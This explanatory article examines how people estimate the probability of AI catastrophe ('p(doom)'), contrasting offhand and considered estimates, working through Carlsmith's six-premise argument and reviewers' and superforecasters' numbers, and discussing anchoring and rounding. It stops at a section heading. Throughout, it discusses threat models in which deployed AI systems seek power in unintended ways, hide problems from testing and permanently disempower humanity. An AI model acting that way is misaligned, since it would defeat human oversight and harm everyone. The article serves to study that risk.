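# Offhand and considered estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

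## What separates an offhand estimate from a considered one?

An offhand estimate is a probability that a person gives on the spot, for example in the middle of an interview, without a defined event, written reasoning or a chance to revise. A considered estimate is one that a person publishes with a defined event and the reasoning behind it, after time to check and revise it, which for some people means months of written work. People who build or study artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe, informally called p(doom), and lists of these values usually mix the two kinds. Public values run from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

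Until recently, this question mostly concerned specialists. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that in September 2026 millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction, and a panic followed online. Within a lab, Axios observed, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear it as they would a 10% chance that the plane they are about to board will crash.

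### Where the term came from

Tim Tyler, a programmer, was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. He asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that some of them were seeking attention. The term spread as shorthand among AI researchers and the community around LessWrong. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. Yudkowsky, whom some later users took for the term's inventor, dislikes it. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full, he compared the number's social role to that of an astrological sign.

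### Probabilities for an event that can happen only once

Insurers can use the fraction of houses in a district that burn down each year as the probability of a fire. There is no such frequency for AI catastrophe, since nobody can rerun the century. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, illustrates it with a coin that someone tosses exactly once: if probability is simply observed frequency, that coin's chance of heads was either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Richard von Mises, a leading frequency theorist, held that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when it refers to a single person. By that standard, p(doom) is meaningless too, but so is a surgeon's estimate for a particular patient, which few people would give up.

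Another view treats probability as a property of the world, the tendency of a situation to turn out one way. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* applies this view to the 2016 US presidential election. In June of that year, on this view, Hillary Clinton had some objective chance of winning. A prediction market whose price moved from 60% to 80% in a week would be a poor measure of that chance, because the chance itself is unlikely to change so fast.

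Most people who state a p(doom) mean a degree of belief. The statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the classic definition in terms of betting. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would be willing to either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. For someone whose probability is 10%, that price is ten cents.

The betting definition of probability works poorly for the end of the world. Hájek recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end. He stood to win a million pounds, but if he had been right, he could hardly have spent it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek adds that a betting price may measure a person's confidence both that the event will happen and that someone will pay out. If nobody could ever verify the event, a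 bet cannot reveal the person's probability for it. The usual solution is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. This gives p(doom) a meaning, but no financial incentive to answer carefully.

The two remaining checks are weak. The first is coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives human extinction 15% and existential catastrophe 10% has made a mistake, because existential catastrophe includes extinction as well as any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But absurd opinions can also be coherent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, and violates no axiom of probability. The second check is calibration, which compares a person's past probabilities with how often the events happened.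 It works only for questions that already have an answer. A reader can therefore test very little about a p(doom) figure on its own, and most of what they can examine is in the accompanying definition and reasoning.

### Event, time horizon and conditions

A usable estimate specifies the event, the period it covers and the conditions it assumes. The term p(doom) specifies none of these. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the meanings people give it, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future.

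An estimate of the probability of "doom" can change considerably depending on which event the word refers to. It may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people die. PauseAI, a campaign group that collects p(doom) values, cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which the same group of domain experts gave 3% to existential risk from AI and 12% to an AI catastrophe.

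A vaguely defined event can also create an apparent disagreement or hide a real one. A reader of King's essay imagined Alice, who puts her p(doom) at 90% and means human disempowerment, and Bob, who puts his at 5% and means extinction. Bob also thinks disempowerment is very likely, but he is willing to accept it. Alice concludes that Bob expects a safe outcome, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether a world under AI control is acceptable.

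The horizon matters just as much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% per decade, roughly the floor that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, set for extinction within ten years in a post of September 2026. If that rate stays constant, humanity gets through each decade with probability 0.9. About 7.4 decades remain until 2100, so the probability of catastrophe by then is

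1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54,

or 54%. Run backwards, the same formula turns 10% by 2100 into about 1.4% per decade. Two people who both answer "10%" may thus differ sevenfold over how dangerous the next decade is.

The calculation is a poor forecast because it assumes a constant rate, which suits asteroid impacts better than AI. Hubinger, as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. On that view, the risk climbs steeply around the transition to superintelligence and may then fall close to zero if people have learned to keep control. If the whole transition happens within ten years, 10% for the decade might mean little more than 10% for the century. But if it happens in the 2050s, the risk could be low this decade and still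 be high for the century.

Uncertainty about the rate also changes the total probability. Someone who estimates 10% per decade may be giving equal weight to two possibilities, that the danger is 20% per decade and that there is none. Each decade that passes safely is then evidence that there is no danger, and the total probability by 2100 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^7.4), or about 40%.

Some estimates have no time horizon. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book about AI extinction risk, quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, as putting his p(doom) at 50% over an "undefined time period". Over unlimited time, a constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to certainty, so 50% makes sense only if the danger eventually fades.

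Other horizons start from an event instead of a date. In the same collection, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, considers the year after something like human-level AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. These probabilities are conditional on the event happening, so to get a calendar estimate the reader has to multiply them by the chance that it happens by a given date. If catastrophe has a 20% chance once superintelligence exists, someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 gets 10% from that route, and someone who gives it a 5% chance gets 1%.

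Estimates also depend on what people do about the danger, but speakers rarely state what they assume. Yudkowsky's first complaint about p(doom) was that the useful number is conditional on action. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that one person may give a high number because they think the world mostly cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think the world can prevent it but won't. It warns that high numbers could help bring about an avoidable disaster if everyone mistakes the second view for the first.

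### One person, two honest numbers

Even when the event, date and conditions are settled, a person can hold two different estimates. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you did not adjust for the fact that other people disagree. You can use their reasons, as far as you know them, but not the mere fact that they hold their view. An all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to that fact. Aird, for example, found it plausible that an unrecoverable dystopia was more likely than extinction, but few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so he moved part of the way towards their view and based his career decisions on the result.

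He recommends that people say which of the two they are giving, partly to avoid information cascades, in which people adjust to one another's stated beliefs until a community is more certain and more uniform in its views than its evidence warrants. The worry dates back to at least 2008. According to *Independent impression*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, a blog commenter named Rolf Nelson complained that year that the idea had no accepted name, and Yudkowsky suggested the current one.

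In 2024 Hinton said that he put the existential threat above 50%, but that the figure would be 10 to 20% if he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. If Anyone Builds It gives the first figure and Axios gives the second. Both quote him correctly, but a reader who saw the figures separately, without being told what each one represents, could easily conclude that he had changed his mind.

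An independent impression need not be offhand, though the word "impression" suggests it. A comment on Katja Grace's *Impression track records* (2017) notes that the word can mean either a first, instinctive reaction or a considered view that someone reaches before taking in the opinions of others. A person can spend a year forming an independent impression, while someone asked for an all-things-considered estimate may give one in two seconds, mostly from memory of what colleagues say.

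### The four tests

Four questions separate the offhand from the considered:

1. Is the event defined, along with its horizon and conditions?
2. Does the author show the reasoning?
3. Did the author have time to revise?
4. Did the author publish the number as a settled view?

Estimates range from fully considered ones, which pass all four tests, to purely offhand ones, which pass none, and many real estimates pass only some. The tests concern how someone arrived at a number, so an estimate can pass all four and still be badly wrong.

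A precise question can still get an offhand estimate. In 2023, an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, "off the top of my head". The question specified both a date and an event, though one person's death is narrower than most meanings of doom.

The second test matters because, in Yudkowsky's words, "people with the same numbers may have wildly different models". A reader needs to see the reasoning to know whether two people at 20% agree about anything. On the fourth test, speakers often caution against relying on their numbers. Legg, asked in 2011 about extinction from badly built AI, offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he thought nobody had a good estimate. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer a number. In a reply quoted in *Yudkowsky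 on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he explained that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they ...".

The four tests apply to spoken estimates as well as written ones. Bengio told Australia's ABC News in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 percent" for a catastrophic outcome. Despite the casual phrasing, he had calculated the figure from inputs that included a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so some further input must have brought the figure down. He had also spent weeks asking people to argue him out of his worry, so he wasn't presenting his view as settled. His estimate does better than Krakovna's on reasoning but worse on specifying the event, because he left "catastrophic"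 undefined.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. He had all the time he wanted, but he didn't specify an event or a date, or explain the fourfold rise. One more sentence can be enough to specify the event and date and begin an argument. On September 9, 2026, the developer known as 15, founder of the website 15.ai, posted a p(doom) of under 1%. A day later he restated it as the probability that humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI, explaining that he expects humanity always to find ways to intervene.

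The usual formats can still be ordered roughly from offhand to considered, starting with the live answer and ending with the structured group forecast. The entries below describe what is typical of each.

| Format | Event defined? | Reasoning shown? | Time to revise? | Settled view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interview or podcast answer | If the interviewer defines it | A sentence or two | No | Rarely |
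| Short social media post | Sometimes | Seldom more than a clause | Yes | Often unclear |
| Survey response | Yes, by the survey's authors | No | Little | No |
| Essay with listed probabilities | Yes | In part | Yes | Usually, with caveats |
| Long report | Yes | Yes, step by step | Yes | Yes, until the author revises it |
| Structured group forecast | Yes, with dates | Yes, in written arguments | Yes, over several rounds | For the group |

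Surveys are hard to classify as offhand or considered. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, it asked about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next 100 years, which is far more exact than "doom". The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%. But the respondents gave only numbers, so there is much more evidence of care in the question than in the answers. In a long report such as Joseph Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI, one person is responsible for both the question and the answer. A group forecast adds other people's objections and the chance to respond to them, but its median may be a number that no member of the group believes.

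## How is a considered estimate worked out, and where can it go wrong?

The most explicit way to work out a probability in writing is decomposition, which means splitting the question into steps, giving each step a probability and combining them. The best-known example for AI is by Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates how likely it is that AI systems that people have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

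### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true. His 80% for strong incentives, for example, assumes that people can already build the systems in question. Multiplying the six numbers therefore gives the probability that all six premises are true. The table shows his numbers, the product after each step, and the final answer if one number changes by ten percentage points while the other five stay the same.

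| By 2070 | Probability | Running product | Answer if 10 points lower | Answer if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
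| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) |

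The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. The 65% for feasibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress. He does not defend the figure in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own forecasts. He put incentives at 80% because he expected planning and an understanding of the wider world to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialized systems could do those tasks instead.

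The exact wording of such a premise matters because it determines what the probability refers to. In a later online discussion, a critic described the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other participants pointed out that the premise concerns strong incentives to build systems with all three listed properties, and the critic accepted the correction. They could correct the mistake because the premise was written out, whereas a bare "5%" would have given them no premises to check.

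To reach his 40% estimate for the difficulty of alignment, Carlsmith distinguished a system that would be safe in any situation from one that is safe in practice. He found it much harder to judge how difficult the second would be to build. A perfectly safe system is very hard to build because developers using machine learning search for systems that score well on some measure of behavior, and they neither control nor fully understand the objectives that result. But to be safe in practice, a system only has to behave safely in the situations it meets, and developers can train against visible power-seeking and restrict what the system can do. Carlsmith also expected testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless the system hid them.

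Carlsmith thought that if dangerous systems were tempting to use and easier to build than safe ones, somebody would probably deploy them, so he gave a 65% chance to a trillion dollars of damage. The other 35% covers the chance that smaller accidents would come first and frighten people into acting. He gave disempowerment 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the loss of all human power. He gave the last premise 95% but admitted he hadn't thought about it much.

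Changing the probability of any one premise by ten points keeps the answer between 3.9% and 6.4%, but this assumes the other five numbers are right. If all six rise by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, the answer is 12.7%. If all six fall by ten points, it is 1.6%. When one person supplies every number, errors in the same direction are quite likely, since general pessimism or optimism can affect all of them. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

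The arithmetic also leaves out some of his thinking. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". He also had two doubts that belong to no particular step: that visions of the future as specific as this one usually turn out wrong, and that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for worrying about AI. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but only "hazily", so a reader cannot tell how much they changed any number.

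### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note contains no new probabilities for the premises and no reasons for the change. By the tests in the previous section, the revised figure is therefore less considered than the one it replaced, although it is more recent.

At least two kinds of change to his original numbers could produce such a rise. If he had become certain of the first two premises and left the rest alone, the estimate would have been 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Nobody could be certain of them in 2022, but news about AI progress could have moved the estimate most of the way to that figure without changing his view of how dangerous such systems would be. Adding ten percentage points to every premise would also have produced such a rise. We can't tell which of these changes, if either,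 resembles what happened.

Carlsmith came closest to an explanation in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay about changing one's mind. For years he had accepted the argument intellectually but still expected a normal future at a gut level. He remembered asking someone at an Oxford research institute how he should picture AI killing everyone, and being told "whirling knives". At the time he took his gut reaction as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He later gave it less weight, because gut reactions are unreliable when the thing in question is still abstract. For example, a recruit may sincerely say that he expects the trenches to be terrible and still be shocked by them.

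The essay also contains a test for whether a revision is reasonable. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold in future, so you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double. Someone at 5% who saw a 60% chance of ending up at 10% would already have an average of at least 6%. Carlsmith doubled his estimate in thirteen months, which was a mistake only if he could have predicted the rise. He had noticed a suspicious pattern, in himself and in others, of becoming more worried each time a better model came out, although everyone knew that better models were coming.

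### Does multiplying steps push the answer down?

Yudkowsky calls the main objection to this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles, gave Trump about an even chance of clearing each one, and arrived at 2%, but Trump cleared all six.

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can give too low an estimate in several ways. When people estimate a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose two steps each look 40% likely on their own. If they are independent, the chance of both is 16%. But if the same underlying fact drives both, such as AI systems being very hard to understand, the second might be 80% likely once the first has happened, and the chance of both is 32%. People are also reluctant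 to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each additional step lowers the result. Six steps at 90% give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Finally, the catastrophe may happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later Yudkowsky's co-author on a book, made this objection when he reviewed the report. He used a shorter version in the appendix, which has three premises. Carlsmith gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He described these as quick estimates and thought the result was still a bit too low, probably because he had not corrected properly for the fallacy. Most of his remaining hope was that humanity might have more time than he expected.

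Soares also objected to the argument's framing. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for catastrophe to happen, whereas Soares thinks many things must all go right for humanity to survive. The forecaster Eli Lifland had a similar complaint, and wanted to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The framing can decide the answer, because six requirements for survival, at 80% each, leave a 26% chance of survival, and the same reluctance to write down numbers near 100% now raises the estimate of catastrophe.

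Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He replied that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, and also in terms of things going well. Each version again gave about 5% for catastrophe. This agreement is weak evidence, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent and conceded that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

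He agreed that catastrophe could come by other routes, which makes the product a lower bound. But in the online discussion of his draft, he doubted that scenarios outside the premises made up more than about half of the risk. If he was right, including them would at most double the 5% to 10%, still far below 77%. He suspected that most people who rejected his answer would also reject his probabilities for the steps, not just the decision to multiply them.

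A different problem arises when the probability of each step is itself very uncertain. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest on AI forecasts, reached a best estimate of about 1.6% and argued that averages mislead in such cases. If two independent steps are each equally likely to have a true chance of 50% or 1%, the average for each is 25.5%, and the average product is about 6.5%. Yet in three of the four possible combinations, the product is 0.5% or less. Bates could therefore argue that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, even though some possible worlds are much more dangerous. For someone deciding how much to worry, however, the average is still the relevant number. If they can't tell which of the four combinations is real, a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on catastrophe is about six and a half cents.

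### The same premises, different people

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen outsiders, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, to review the report. In the accompanying form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough probabilities even though the claims were imprecise, because it preferred them to words like "plausible". It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy. Carlsmith (2023) published their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

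The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's numbers and those of the eight named reviewers who gave a probability for all six premises.

| | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
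| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
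| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Soares read the same report and answered roughly the same question, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million. Thorstad's is one in five million, and Soares's is above 77%. Most of the other reviewers' estimates are much closer together, and the median of all twelve is a little under 3%.

Fairly modest disagreements about the premises can multiply into a large disagreement about the final probability. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise, and they nearly agree about incentives. But Kokotajlo is higher on every premise, so their products, 0.4% and 65%, differ by a factor of more than 100. The table shows that they differ most on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that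 behave well, while Kokotajlo doubted that society would get suitable warnings or respond to them adequately.

The table also allows a rough check of Carlsmith's prediction that people would mainly dispute the steps. For seven of the eight named reviewers, multiplying their six numbers gives almost exactly their overall figure. The exception is Kokotajlo, whose numbers multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%, and who listed the multiple-stage fallacy among his worries. The other seven disagree with Carlsmith about the premises, as he predicted. But some of them may have got their overall figure by multiplying, in which case the match is little evidence of what they would have answered if asked for the conclusion directly.

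The superforecasters provide a better comparison, since they gave an overall forecast as well as one for each premise. Multiplying their medians for the premises gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall forecast of 1%. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce such a gap, but so can using medians, even when nobody has made a mistake. The forecaster in the middle on one premise may not be in the middle on the next, so the product of the medians may not match any forecaster's view.

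They were more inclined than Carlsmith to expect powerful systems that are hard to make safe, but far more confident that people would contain the consequences. Their medians for the premises up to and including the difficulty of alignment multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians from there to existential catastrophe multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Part of this second gap is hardly about forecasting. They gave only 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith regarded that claim as largely a question of ethics. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would more than double the product of their medians.

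The forecasters worked out these estimates separately at first, then challenged one another as a team, and had a last chance to update in May 2023. Carlsmith nonetheless moved only somewhat towards them. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to the distant future. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. But he accepted that the superforecasters' low numbers had to make him a little less confident, since higher ones would have made him more worried. The skeptical and concerned groups in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* were also slow to move, and ended about 20 percentage points apart.

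Some of the variation comes from wording that even a long report cannot make completely unambiguous. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. An anonymous computer scientist who reviewed the report may have misread the last premise. All these figures also leave out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, warned that a narrow category produces a low number and may give readers a false sense of security. The commenter suggested publishing a broader estimate next to it. Lifland did this in his review, giving 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35 to 40% for any existential catastrophe from AI.

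### Pressure towards a respectable number

A carefully calculated estimate can still be wrong if its author shades the numbers to seem sensible. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this worry in the discussion under the draft report. He thought that being about 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070 was "an awful lot of confidence". More generally, he thought that writers in effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy belonged, had a record of publishing low numbers on AI. Because a low number for a strange danger feels cautious and a high one sounds alarmist, each writer has a reason to shade the number down, which skews the community's picture of the risk.

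Bensinger gave two examples. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, wrote that transformative AI had "at least" a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which gave readers the bottom of his range but not the top. In 2017 the careers organization 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would have put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had left the view of most of these specialists out of its range without telling its readers.

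Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that figure of 80% and offered to bet against it. Bensinger then surveyed researchers, and one commenter summarized the typical answer as about 30%. This was lower than Bensinger had expected, but roughly ten times the estimates that the commenter attributed to Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours and others. The commenter thought both sets of estimates were biased, the lower ones because an author or organization gains credibility from a low number, and the survey's because people who choose to work on AI safety tend to have been worried already.

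Carlsmith replied that the criticism confused the best guess with the higher estimates that a cautious person may well want to plan around. He said that authors can inflate a number to be safe as well as shrink it to look respectable, and that he had tried to avoid both. He also disputed Bensinger's account of what specialists believed, having consulted a number of them himself. His reply can't settle whether the pressure affected him, because he would find such an influence hard to notice in himself. He later raised his estimate, as we would expect if Bensinger was right, but a sincere reaction to faster AI progress would have raised it too.

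### Estimates without the arithmetic

Many considered estimates do not involve multiplication. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's future, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave existential catastrophe from unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance over the next hundred years, more than half of the 1 in 6 he gave for all causes combined. Ord gave this number after chapters of argument, but he did not derive it from a list of premises. He started from a rough expert view that there was about an even chance of AI being able to outperform people at almost every task within the century. He then argued that it would not be shocking if such systems inherited the future, given how hard it might be to align them with human values.

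A reader can work out from this that if the chance of such AI is 1 in 2, and nearly all the risk depends on its arrival, the chance of catastrophe once it arrives is about 1 in 5. The book doesn't break that 1 in 5 down further, so a critic who thinks it's too high can't point to which number is wrong. But Ord's method doesn't force the answer down as steps accumulate, and it doesn't exclude scenarios that don't fit a premise. He wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%.

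Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's original 5% may not conflict. Ord's period runs about fifty years longer, and Carlsmith expected his number to be higher for later dates. Carlsmith's premises also cover only one kind of AI catastrophe.

A person can also reason carefully in public without arriving at a number. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In September 2026 he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, set up by his fellow medalist Jacob Tsimerman, and decided he ought to think about the danger properly. He described his progress in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), saying at the start that he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

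He works through the arguments in layers. The bottom layer is the objections people think of when they first hear of the danger, the next is the common replies, and the next is the replies to those. He begins with an objection he once relied on, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He used it in January 2025 in a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky. The conversation was never published, and he thinks this is probably because he had little to offer beyond the bottom layer. Much of the essay responds to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he was long reluctant to open but then read within a day.

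Gowers offers no estimate, but he does well on the previous section's tests. He specifies that he means human extinction caused by AI, shows his reasoning, and took the time to abandon a first draft when events made it out of date. The layers serve a different purpose from Carlsmith's premises. They can show readers that a favorite objection already has an answer, but not how much to change their probability if that answer is good.

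Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject partly because he was afraid of where it might lead, which nobody could tell from his arithmetic. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He compares this to his refusal, years earlier, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

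## What shapes a number given on the spot?

Carlsmith's estimate shifted with his mood even though he had months to work on it, whereas a podcast guest has only a few seconds to answer. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have studied several influences on quick numerical answers, but mostly with questions about health, consumer products or general knowledge, so applying their results to AI involves some guesswork. The effects of wording and answer format are better documented, because researchers have measured them on questions about human extinction.

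### A number already in the question

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen or heard. In a classic experiment reported in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

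An interviewer who asks "Last year you told us 20%. Is it higher now?" is also prompting a comparison and then an estimate. The wheel's number was obviously irrelevant, but a guest's earlier figure may come from long thought, so staying near it can be sensible. The guest may also be reluctant to contradict it in public. In either case, quoting the old figure could make the guest's opinion look more stable than it is.

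Most participants probably had little idea of the right answer, which made them easier for the wheel to influence. Someone with a settled view on AI should be harder to influence. A quoted number can also pull an answer up or down towards it, so we can't tell whether an anchored answer is too high or too low without knowing what the speaker would otherwise have said.

### Round numbers

Almost every well-known p(doom) between 1% and 99% is a multiple of five. One exception is the 12% that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave in August 2025. People round probabilities on other subjects too. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of various future events. The paper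 warned against the usual practice of taking such answers at face value.

A person's other answers can show how coarsely they round. If someone only ever says 0, 50 or 100, their 50 could stand for anything from 25 to 75. If they use every multiple of ten, their 20 probably means something between 15 and 25. This works because rounding is a fairly stable habit. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) studied survey answers from 2002 to 2014 and found that each respondent's pattern changed little from one wave to the next. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. Respondents used 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in five.

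Rounding matters most for low estimates of AI risk. If a speaker rounds to the nearest five, "5%" covers 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold range, while "50%" covers only 47.5% to 52.5%. A speaker who rounds to the nearest ten would report 4% as zero and 6% as 10%. People who give finer answers near zero are less affected.

Considered estimates also involve rounding. All six of Carlsmith's original premise probabilities are multiples of 5%. If each could be off by up to 2.5 percentage points, their product could be anywhere from 3.9% to 6.6%, though errors in different directions would tend to cancel.

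Talking to a live interviewer may encourage rounding. *Video in Survey Interviews* compared people who answered a live interviewer over video, watched recordings of an interviewer, or filled in an ordinary web survey. The questions did not concern AI. Significantly more people in the live group than in the web group gave at least one nonzero answer divisible by five. The live group rounded more on six of the seven numerical questions, but the difference was significant on only two. People who watched recordings rounded least, which suggests that having a person wait for the reply matters more than hearing the question aloud.

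Rounding can also be informative. A guest who says "about 20%" when pressed may be correctly conveying that they have no basis for choosing between 17% and 23%. The number becomes misleading when someone later treats the gap between it and another person's 15% as a disagreement.

### When "fifty-fifty" means "I don't know"

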